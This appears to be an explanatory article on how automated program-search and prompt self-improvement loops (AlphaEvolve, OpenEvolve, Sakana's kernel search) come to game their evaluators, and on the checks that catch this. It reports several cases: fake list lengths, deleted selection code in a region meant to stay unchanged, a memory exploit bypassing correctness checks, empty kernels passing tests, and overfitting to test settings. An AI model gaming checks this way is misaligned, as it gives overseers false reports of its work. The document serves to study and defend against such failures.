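Ullrich and Hack then confirmed AlphaDev's minimum for the restricted set. Their shortest program has 11 instructions, but they assume that the numbers are already in registers. Adding three loads and three stores gives 17. The result holds even though their tests leave out ties, because any program that passes the full tests would also pass theirs. For four numbers, they proved a minimum of 20 instructions. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, which matches AlphaDev's program.

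They found these programs by a systematic search on an ordinary notebook computer, with no neural network:

| Numbers to sort | Ullrich and Hack's search | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.097 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours |

The notebook search counted the different arrangements that remained after each instruction and dropped partial programs that had made too little progress. This fast version could discard some of the best programs, so proving the minimum for four numbers required a slower search that took two weeks. The comparison also favours the notebook search because it was designed specifically for sorting. AlphaDev used much more computing power, but the researchers could also apply it to VarInt and other tasks.

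Because Ullrich and Hack could list every shortest program for three numbers, they could time them all and choose the fastest. Inside quicksort, a larger sorting function, their choice took 759 milliseconds, Neri's program 776, a simple handwritten version 778 and AlphaDev's 787. AlphaDev's program was competitive, but not clearly better than careful human code.

The evidence for AlphaDev is stronger on programs with branches, which Ullrich and Hack's search doesn't cover. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. When this random search started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on fixed sorts of three to five numbers and used less computing power. On variable sorts, AlphaDev found faster programs despite starting from scratch. It examined at most 12 million programs, compared with up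 to 31 trillion for the random search.

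## How do program-search loops come to exploit their evaluators, and what stops them?

A program-search loop keeps whatever scores highest, so a program that fools the evaluator can displace programs that solve the task. AlphaDev's exhaustive tests ruled this out for short sorting programs, but most search problems have no complete test. Developers can usually close a known gap with a quick check, such as counting the items a program returns, but the search may then find another gap. A formal proof can rule out wrong outputs for every input if it proves the right theorem, but it doesn't show that the program is fast.

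### How one false score fills a population

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have a language model edit high-scoring programs, called parents, and store the results with their scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation, keep this cycle from settling too early on one solution.

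The descendants of one early success could soon become the parents of every new program, so both systems divide the population into islands that evolve separately. They occasionally copy the best programs from one island to another. The separation preserves variety for a while, but the copying can spread an exploit to every island.

Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands of five programs each. The search chose an island's top program as the parent 70% of the time and one of the other four 30% of the time. As a small worked case, suppose that a program with an exploit outranks every genuine program, that every edited copy of it keeps the exploit, and that the island always drops its lowest-scoring program.

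| Exploits among the five programs | Chance that the next parent is an exploit | Average number of new programs before the next exploit joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 100% | – |

On average, five new programs are enough to fill the island with exploits, or about ten if only half of the edited copies keep the exploit. After every 50 programs, the search copies top programs to the neighbouring islands in a ring, so two rounds of copying reach all five islands. In this example, the exploit would fill the whole population within roughly 125 programs of its first appearance.

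The size of the false gain doesn't affect this speed, because the search picks parents by rank. An exploit that adds 0.001 to the score spreads as fast as one that adds a billion and is much harder to notice. Genuine improvements also spread this way, and better programs can later replace them, but no genuine program can replace an exploit that scores above the true optimum.

Long searches also make rare accidents likely. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AlphaEvolve run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. If one edit in 10,000 creates an exploit, a run of 30,000 programs has a 95% chance of producing at least one.

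### Exploits and the checks that would have caught them

Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The researchers describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but give no rate. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the evaluator has to handle whatever object a candidate returns. One program returned a new kind of list with its own definition of length, so an evaluator that measured the list would get a false length. The evaluator didn't check the output's type. It could have rejected unfamiliar types or copied the contents into an ordinary list before measuring it.

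Some false scores are impossible on their face. Ishibashi and colleagues had their system place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible. The best scores are about 2.636, but some runs recorded scores above ten billion. A simple bound would have exposed these. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. No valid arrangement can therefore score more than

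√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The researchers discarded scores above 3 when they reported their results. Applying the same limit inside the evaluator would have stopped programs with those scores from becoming parents. A false score of 2.7 would still pass, so the evaluator also needs to check directly that the circles fit and don't overlap.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to look for rules that decide which tokens a language model keeps in its cache. The cache stores intermediate results for each token of a prompt and can take up more memory than the model itself. The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions with the reduced cache, but it did not check the size of a rule's output.

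Two of four runs produced rules that scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 with the full cache. In both, an edit had deleted the few characters of code that selected the top tokens from a reordered list. The rules therefore kept every token, and the evaluator did not count how many were kept. When the researchers restored the missing characters and discarded 88% of the cache, the rules scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best genuine rule scored 84.6.

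The deletion could easily have been a simple mistake. Selection keeps any mistake that raises the score, so an exploit can arise without any intent on the language model's part.

In a longer run, the search had a genuine rule that scored 90.7 at iteration 1,073. At iteration 1,264, a program with the same deletion scored 95.6 and took first place, and the search didn't keep the genuine rule. The deletion was in a part of the file that the language model was not supposed to change. Comments in the code marked the boundary, but OpenEvolve neither mentioned it in the default prompt nor enforced it when applying edits. Poudel and colleagues now treat a rule that breaks the size limit as invalid at every stage of testing.

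### GPU kernels that pass their tests

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster GPU kernels, programs that run on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard AI software library.

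Outside analysts could not confirm the performance gains that Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which allowed it to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The evaluation lacked a barrier between the candidate program and the evaluator's memory. The company later published a paper on more robust kernel testing. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among reports of programs that exploited bugs in test software or weak timing methods.

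*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) audited 229 of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels, passing 94, failing 120 and leaving 15 undecided. Most of the failures did not involve wrong answers. The audit found evidence of wrong output in 35 kernels and evidence that 93 relied on ready-made library routines for the core calculation. The original instructions did not ban such routines outright, so many of these kernels broke the auditors' rule but not the developer's.

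To detect hidden library use, the audit replaces the result of a suspected library call with random noise. If the kernel's final output changes, the kernel depended on that call. Checking only whether the output is correct can't reveal this, because a library routine gives the right answer.

Li and colleagues also tested six validators, the programs that decide whether to accept a kernel. In the two largest collections of AI-written kernels, 56–71% of the accepted kernels that the audit could judge failed the audit, depending on the validator. Only 4–10% showed wrong output. Human reviewers, who allowed openly declared library use, found that 44–52% failed. These rates depend heavily on the rules, but even 4–10% wrong output is high for a check that supplies a reward.

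Like the *KernelAudit* study, *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) found kernels that get credit for a library's work. In its test, the model Kimi-K2.6 produced 23 correct kernels, but only ten of them spent most of their running time in code written in the requested language.

Some faults don't affect the output on any current machine. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes kernels that read outside their assigned memory. Today's GPUs still return the same results, but future ones may not.

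### Varying the inputs and repeating the runs

Benchmarks usually test a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size (KernelBench uses five). Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical programming mistakes in nine kernels and added 15 correct kernels to the test set. A fixed-size check accepted all nine faulty kernels. A stricter check varied the input sizes, compared the results with a high-precision calculation and allowed only smaller differences. It rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones.

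One planted mistake shows why size matters. The softmax function turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with each number x getting a share proportional to e^x. The kernel processes numbers in blocks, so a row of three leaves an empty slot in a block of four. That slot should contain −∞, which adds nothing to the total of the e^x values. The faulty kernel puts 0 there, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the total, so each number in the row (0, 0, 0) gets a share of 1/4 instead of 1/3.

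A row of 256 fills its block exactly, so the mistake has no effect, and testing any number of random rows of that length would have missed it. Tests at regular sizes like this one missed it in all ten attempts, while tests at awkward sizes caught it in six of ten. A random mixture of sizes caught it in 13 of 30.

The experiment provides little evidence of how often real kernels fail, because Sarkar planted the mistakes. The fixed-size check may also have been more lenient than the benchmarks it represents. It accepted a kernel that doubled every output because it was missing a factor of one half. Li and colleagues report that KernelBench allows differences of about 0.0001 for standard-precision numbers, a tolerance that should normally catch that mistake.

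Kernels can also produce different outputs for the same input. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if two of them use the same memory without a fixed order, the result can depend on which accesses it first. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, look for such faults by running a kernel repeatedly on one input and comparing every bit of the results. They also delay some memory operations to change the order.

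An AI agent planted synchronisation faults in working kernels, which gave 143 usable test cases. The method caught 92 of them, and 90 of those showed up in repeated runs without added delays. Of the 51 it missed, 28 never changed the final result and three were in code that never ran. The other 20 were inside groups of 32 threads that the tool could not separate. The test took a median of 88 seconds on ordinary kernels, so it is fast enough to run inside a search.

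Delays mattered more in very large kernels, which run an entire model at once. The method found four previously unreported problems there, including two clear bugs. Two of the four problems appeared only with delays.

Repeated runs can't catch a kernel that gives the same wrong answer every time. Two of the 100 kernels that an AI agent wrote for the *RESOLVE* study did no work, yet passed KernelBench's tests. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues discovered them because neither kernel ever accessed memory. An empty kernel can pass if the memory reserved for its output still holds the reference program's answer. Filling that memory with meaningless values before each run would prevent this.

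### Isolating the scorer and reviewing suspicious programs

Developers can prevent some exploits by running each candidate in a separate process that has no access to the evaluator's memory, answers or clock. The *KernelAudit* procedure starts a fresh process for each kernel and checks whether the kernel has altered the timing functions. It caught both planted attempts to tamper with the clock, but missed a planted kernel that hid some of its work in a separate queue, where the timer might not count it. The audit found no timing violations among its 716 kernels, but because it missed that planted kernel, this is only weak evidence that there were none. None of these studies compared the same search with and without isolation, so they don't show how many exploits isolation prevents.

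Developers can also look for loopholes before a search begins. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a second AI agent that checks the planned experiment against a list of known exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues report that this agent was effective at finding common exploits, but they give no counts, and new exploits still emerged during the runs. The mathematicians therefore often launched a short trial, examined the highest-scoring results, repaired the evaluator and started again. This wastes much less time than discovering a loophole after several days of search.

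A third approach removes suspicious programs during the search. In Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads each scored program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags can't become parents. The next table compares runs on the circle problem with and without this step. Each row covers two runs with the same token budget.

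| Model writing the programs | Exploit detection | Programs per run | Programs flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

The stronger model kept producing exploits even though any exploit the detector flagged was barred from having descendants. In another version, where the agents could read a database of earlier attempts, the rate was 16.6%. Each version was run twice, so that difference may be due to chance.

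The paper says that detection improved the stronger model's search, but the best valid scores don't show an improvement. Detection used tokens, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. The task may also have been too easy to show a benefit. The stronger model matched the best human result after about a tenth of its budget, so a takeover later in the run would have had little effect on its best valid score. A fairer test would use a problem on which genuine programs keep improving for the whole run.

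The researchers did not measure the detector's accuracy. The detector used the weaker model, which may have missed subtle exploits by the stronger one. For the weaker model's own programs, the rate of zero is at least plausible, because its runs without detection produced no impossible scores.

If stronger models do produce more exploits, developers can't expect better models to solve the problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argues that the same optimisation leads to both discoveries and exploits. Making the search less inventive would reduce both.

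### What a proof guarantees

A proof can replace tests of whether an edited program still gives the right output. Ye and colleagues had AI agents rewrite programs in Lean, a language that can both run programs and check proofs. The agents had to supply a faster program and a proof that it returns the same result as the original on every input.

One of their examples finds the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked from a list without changing the order. For (3, 1, 2, 5), the answer is 3, from 1, 2 and 5. The original program tries both taking and skipping each number, so on an increasing list each extra number doubles the work. The agent's version records partial answers in a table and ran about 4,500 times as fast on the test inputs. The theorem states that

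for every list of integers, new program(list) = original program(list).

Lean checks each step of the proof, so the two programs must give the same output for lists of any length, which no set of tests could guarantee. The agent could not have gained anything by memorising the answers to test cases.

The theorem doesn't prove that the original program is right. If the original had accepted equal neighbours by mistake, it would return 2 for the list (2, 2) instead of 1. The new program would then have to repeat the mistake for the proof to succeed.

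A theorem can also be true but too weak. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that theorem. The theorem must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Requiring the new program to always give the same output as an existing one avoids this problem, because it specifies the output completely, but it also preserves any faults in the existing program.

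Candidates can also exploit a proof-based evaluator. An agent could alter the original program or add the desired conclusion as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues copy each submission into a fresh version of the project in which the original program is unchanged. They allow only three standard axioms and reject the placeholder that Lean accepts in unfinished proofs. They also forbid submissions that prove one program correct but run another.

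Under these rules, the agents produced faster versions of 156 of 189 small programs. The median speed across all 189 rose by about 12%, and a few programs became far faster because the agents replaced a long loop with a formula.

Real applications are harder, because few are written in Lean. Ye and colleagues used agents to translate 40 existing programs into Lean from languages such as C and Rust. The translations passed 88% of the hidden tests that the original programs passed, and the team then optimised 17 of them. The proofs show that the optimised code matches the translations, but not that the translations match the original programs. The optimised code beat the translations in 47 of 51 application tests but beat the original programs in only three.

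### Proving that GPU kernels are equivalent

Exact equality is too strict a test for most GPU kernels. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Tests therefore allow small differences, which means they can miss faults that change the output only slightly.

*RESOLVE* avoids this problem by proving that the candidate and reference kernels are equal for exact real numbers, ignoring rounding. An agent first rewrites both kernels as simpler programs with as little parallel work as possible. Each simplified program must match its original bit for bit on every test input. An agent then translates both programs into a verification language and proves that they carry out the same calculation. The agent writes the specification from the reference alone, so the candidate can't influence the standard it has to meet.

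Vedadi Gargary and colleagues put 14 kernels through the full process and proved 11 equivalent to their references. Two used operations that the verification language didn't yet support. The remaining kernel replaced an exponential with an approximation, which may be accurate enough in practice but is not equal in exact arithmetic. The process took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, so it is better suited to a final check than to a search that produces thousands of candidates.

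The guarantee is also weaker than it would be for a program written in Lean, because the proof covers translations of the kernels, and only tests check that these match the kernels that run. A kernel that behaved differently from its translation on some untested input could still pass.

### Why a proved program can still get a false score

Even a perfect proof that two programs are equivalent doesn't show which is faster, so speed still has to be measured. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that timed 500 pairs of identical programs. On average, one program in each pair appeared 1.12 times as fast as the other, and in the top 5% of cases the apparent gain reached 1.91 times. Their own median gain is about the same size as that average error, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Ye and colleagues reduced the noise by timing each pair nine times in alternating order.

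A search makes timing errors worse because it keeps the luckiest measurements. Suppose 100 programs are equally fast and each measurement has a typical random error of 5%. The best of them will appear about 12% faster than the average. If the search makes that program the next parent, it will have chosen it by chance. Timing the winner again, and using only the new measurement, removes this false gain.

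## What can held-out data catch, and when does it stop working?

Held-out data can show that a loop's apparent gains came from luck or from overfitting to the items used to select them. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found that loops selecting on 16 items ended with scores 13 to 20 percentage points above their accuracy on held-out items. Held-out data stops working once its results start to guide the search, and it can't expose a flaw in an evaluator that scores both the selection items and the held-out items.

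### Why the best score is too high

A loop compares candidates on a group of test items called the selection set. An acceptance rule then uses the scores to decide what to keep, for example a new version only if it beats the old one by 3 points. The search favors lucky accuracy scores just as it favors lucky timings, so the winning score tends to be too high, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

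Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and the selection set has 200 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the true accuracy.

Candidates usually answer the same items, and similar versions get mostly the same ones right. An easy set of items therefore raises all their scores together without favouring any candidate. If any two versions disagree on 10% of 200 items, the part of the error that differs between candidates is only √(0.05/200), or about 1.6 points. The highest-scoring of 20 candidates then looks about 3 points better than an equally good old version.

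A paired comparison uses this by counting only the items on which the two versions disagree. The standard error of the difference between them is then about 2.2 points, compared with 4.6 if each version had its own 200 items. Requiring a candidate to win by 3.7 points would reject 95% of equally good candidates tested one at a time, but the best of 20 such candidates would clear that margin about a third of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a margin of about 6 points, which would also reject most real improvements of 2 or 3 points.

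### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models improve their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items every round. Under the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, it replaced the current instruction if the best new version scored even slightly higher. The researchers measured real progress on 600 held-out items.

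The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question." After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. False gains are more common when most candidates are harmful. A rewrite that is truly 2 points worse, measured with a standard error of 2 points, will look better 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will be about 3 points too high on average.

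The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items, but only 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

Reusing the selection set can also make the loop keep a version that won by luck. If the current version's score is 10 points too high and a new version's score is accurate, a real improvement of 5 points looks like a loss of 5, and the loop rejects it. In the second half of the runs, the current version's score was too high by about 14 points with 16 items, 7 with 64 and 2 with 256. It is less clear how many real improvements the loop rejected for this reason. In runs that tested every candidate on held-out data, 14% of late candidates seemed better by up to 1.8 points and the loop accepted almost none of them, but differences that small are within the measurement error.

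### Which acceptance rules helped

Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. A significance test accepts a new version only if chance would produce such a lopsided set of disagreements less than 5% of the time. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and requires it to win on the other half too. The pilot-based rule adjusts each measured gain using the typical effect of rewrites in an earlier run, and accepts the candidate if the adjusted gain is still positive. The table shows the average held-out gain in points over eight runs.

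| Model size and task | Greedy, 16 items | Significance test, 16 | Select-then-confirm, 16 | Pilot-based, 16 | Greedy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 | 3.1 |

None of the stricter rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. The significance test blocked harmful changes mainly because it blocked nearly all changes, and with the larger model on TREC it accepted one rewrite in eight runs. A larger selection set helped on TREC but required 16 times as much evaluation.

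The stricter rules did help with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the pilot-based rule did 0.77 points better. The pilot-based rule accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions and greedy acceptance did so in 44%, but more than half of the candidates the pilot-based rule accepted were still harmful.

*PACE* (2026) proposes a test that checks the evidence after every item. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on each disagreement, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the new version when the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. *PACE* reports no false acceptances across a range of settings.

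But reaching 20 takes at least eight wins, which seldom happens with 16 items. In Hu and Tang's test of single decisions, this method gained 0.02 points per decision with 16 items and 0.43 with 128. Greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points per decision with 16 items and gained 0.50 with 128. The guarantee also covers only one fixed candidate tested on fresh items, so picking the best of four candidates first, or reusing the items, invalidates it.

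Established tools have this problem too. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, seemed to gain 18.8 points on Banking77 with 16 validation items, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, the measured and real gains nearly matched, but the real gain was no larger because the bigger set took up evaluations that GEPA could have used to test more candidates.

### Kernels that won only on the tested settings

A search can also overfit to the settings in which it tests programs. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up GPU kernels for Apple computers. The 10 Metal-Sci tasks come from scientific computing and the 12 Metal-ZK tasks from cryptography. Each search scored its kernels on three configurations, which specify details such as problem size. Gallego then ran the winning kernel on one held-out configuration.

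The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the tested configurations. On held-out configurations, 16 of the 53 (30%) gave wrong output or failed to reach a 5% gain.

| Reason for failure | Kernels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the tested settings | 9 | 8.1 times as fast on degree-2 problems, but 10% slower on degree 3 |
| Wrong output in an untested setting | 2 | Worked in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, but failed in 24 |
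| Method suited to the test data | 3 | A 6.9-fold speedup on evenly spread data almost vanished on uneven data |
| No room to improve | 2 | The starting program already ran at 97% of the hardware limit |

The last two kernels had no fault, so 14 of the failures reflect overfitting. Overfitting was avoidable in the kernel that failed in 24 dimensions. *Metal-Sci* (2026) reports that Gemini made the same structural change but kept general code for other dimensions, and its version worked.

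Reading the code would have exposed many of these kernels, because they contained explicit checks for the tested values. But one kernel had no such check and still ran at a third of the starting speed on the held-out configuration, because a routine that was fast when used three times needed too many registers when used 15 times.

A held-out configuration is less useful if the model knows what it is. Three task descriptions included the held-out configuration by mistake, and some models wrote special code for it. Gallego repeated those searches with and without the disclosure. On one cryptographic task, GPT-5.5's kernel ran 2.3 times as fast as the starting program on the held-out configuration when the model had been told the configuration, but 32% slower than the starting program when it hadn't. Models can also guess common values. Testing at held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed problems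 in two kernels because the models had prepared for powers of two.

The 30% figure is a rough estimate because Gallego used one type of chip and ran most searches only once. A language model classified the failures, and another grader agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases.

### A smaller gain than the search suggested

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One run tried about 2,500 designs and scored them on validation data. On separate test data, the final design had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the standard type of probe from which the search started. This improvement was smaller than the validation scores had suggested.

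Kramár and colleagues think that a large early drop in validation error came partly from luck, because a probe's accuracy depends on its random starting weights. Among 2,500 equally good designs with independent errors, the luckiest would score about 3.5 standard deviations better than average. Training each design four times and averaging the scores would halve that false gain. The researchers reduced the noise this way, scoring each design over several training runs.

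Luck may not explain the whole gap, because the test data also included kinds of prompt missing from the validation data, such as jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safeguards. The final design had a lower overall error than the standard probe, but it missed 11.3% of a set of known jailbreaks, compared with 2.4% for the standard probe. The search had not scored designs on jailbreaks, so only the test data could reveal this weakness.

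### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A score on held-out data is trustworthy because the candidates don't depend on those data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this independence disappears when earlier results on the same data influence what someone tries next.

Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this problem in *The Ladder* by attacking a competition leaderboard that uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The kept submissions score about 50.6% on average, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a simple calculation, 200 submissions raise the leaderboard score to about 55% and 800 raise it to about 60%, while accuracy on new labels stays at 50%. A self-improvement loop could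 unintentionally do much the same by combining many small edits that each raised the score by luck.

In general, the false gain from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best, so failed attempts reveal very little. Ignoring constants, the Ladder's error is at most about (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the attack's false gain on an ordinary leaderboard by ten, as long as the gain stays small. The same increase multiplies the bound on the Ladder's error by only 1.26.

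Ordinary use seems to make a held-out set unreliable much more slowly than an attack does. In a real competition with 1,785 submissions, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting on the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder ranked the leading entries almost identically. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats the old one are already behaving much like the Ladder. A greedy loop makes the same comparison but accepts any improvement, however small. With 16 items, even the Ladder's guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

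A held-out set becomes unreliable sooner when parallel searches share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten searches that share a held-out set would therefore need about ten times as much data as a single search for the same accuracy.

Dwork and colleagues propose a different method, Thresholdout, which compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

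The method can answer a huge number of queries if few of them reveal overfitting, but its guarantee is very conservative. By the paper's formula, answering 1,000 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence, when up to ten may reveal overfitting, takes about 70 million held-out items. Developers with less data would have to find suitable settings by experiment.

Gallego calculates that a developer needs many more configurations when the loop receives more detailed feedback. If the feedback includes only which kernel won, about 530 configurations are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that a ten-round search overstates its score by no more than a tenth of the scoring range. If it includes exact speeds, the developer needs about 67,000. Gallego's searches used three configurations and gave the loop the speeds.

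### Fresh data, limited feedback or one final test

Drawing fresh items every round prevents wear and lock-in, but each round is still subject to the winner's curse. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items and three runs. The loop gained 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused its items. It accepted twice as many rewrites, and 39% were harmful, compared with 25% with reuse. With reuse, the current version's inflated score may have acted as a margin that kept out bad rewrites. The experiment is small, but it suggests that fresh data work better with an acceptance rule that requires a clear gain.

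Limiting the feedback saves data, but it hides real improvements smaller than the margin. These improvements can matter in a long search that advances by small steps.

A single final test needs the fewest evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used for selection with 16 items. The test removed an average overstatement of 10.8 points and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a test this small often can't show whether a particular run made progress. Detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

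The final test also loses its value if a developer responds to a bad result by changing the loop and testing again on the same items. Kramár and colleagues recommend running a small search first and finding out why held-out results lag behind the optimised score before running a larger one. This is a good way to find faults, but the held-out results then influence the design of the next search, so the developer needs another untouched set for the final figure.

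### When both sets share a faulty evaluator

New test items don't help if the evaluator makes the same mistake on them. Kramár and colleagues had an evaluator with this kind of flaw in a separate AlphaEvolve run, which searched for prompts that produce jailbreaks. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and the search sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers. These jailbreaks would have scored well on held-out requests too. The researchers fixed the evaluator by counting a missing response as a failure.

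The language-model judge from the first section accepted about 84% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. If 60% of a model's answers are right, this judge accepts 64% of all its answers. Suppose the model then learns a phrase that makes the judge accept every wrong answer. The acceptance rate rises to 90% on both old and new questions, although the model is still right only 60% of the time.

Held-out data can also contain the same wrong reference answers or the same questions as the selection set. Hu and Tang found 12 held-out TREC questions that also appeared in the pool they drew selection items from. Removing these questions did not change the main conclusions.

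To catch a faulty evaluator, a developer needs a second one with different weaknesses, such as people who check a sample of answers or a program that tests a property the first evaluator ignores. If the first score keeps rising while the second falls, the search is probably exploiting a flaw in the first evaluator. Even if both scores rise, the two evaluators may share a flaw.
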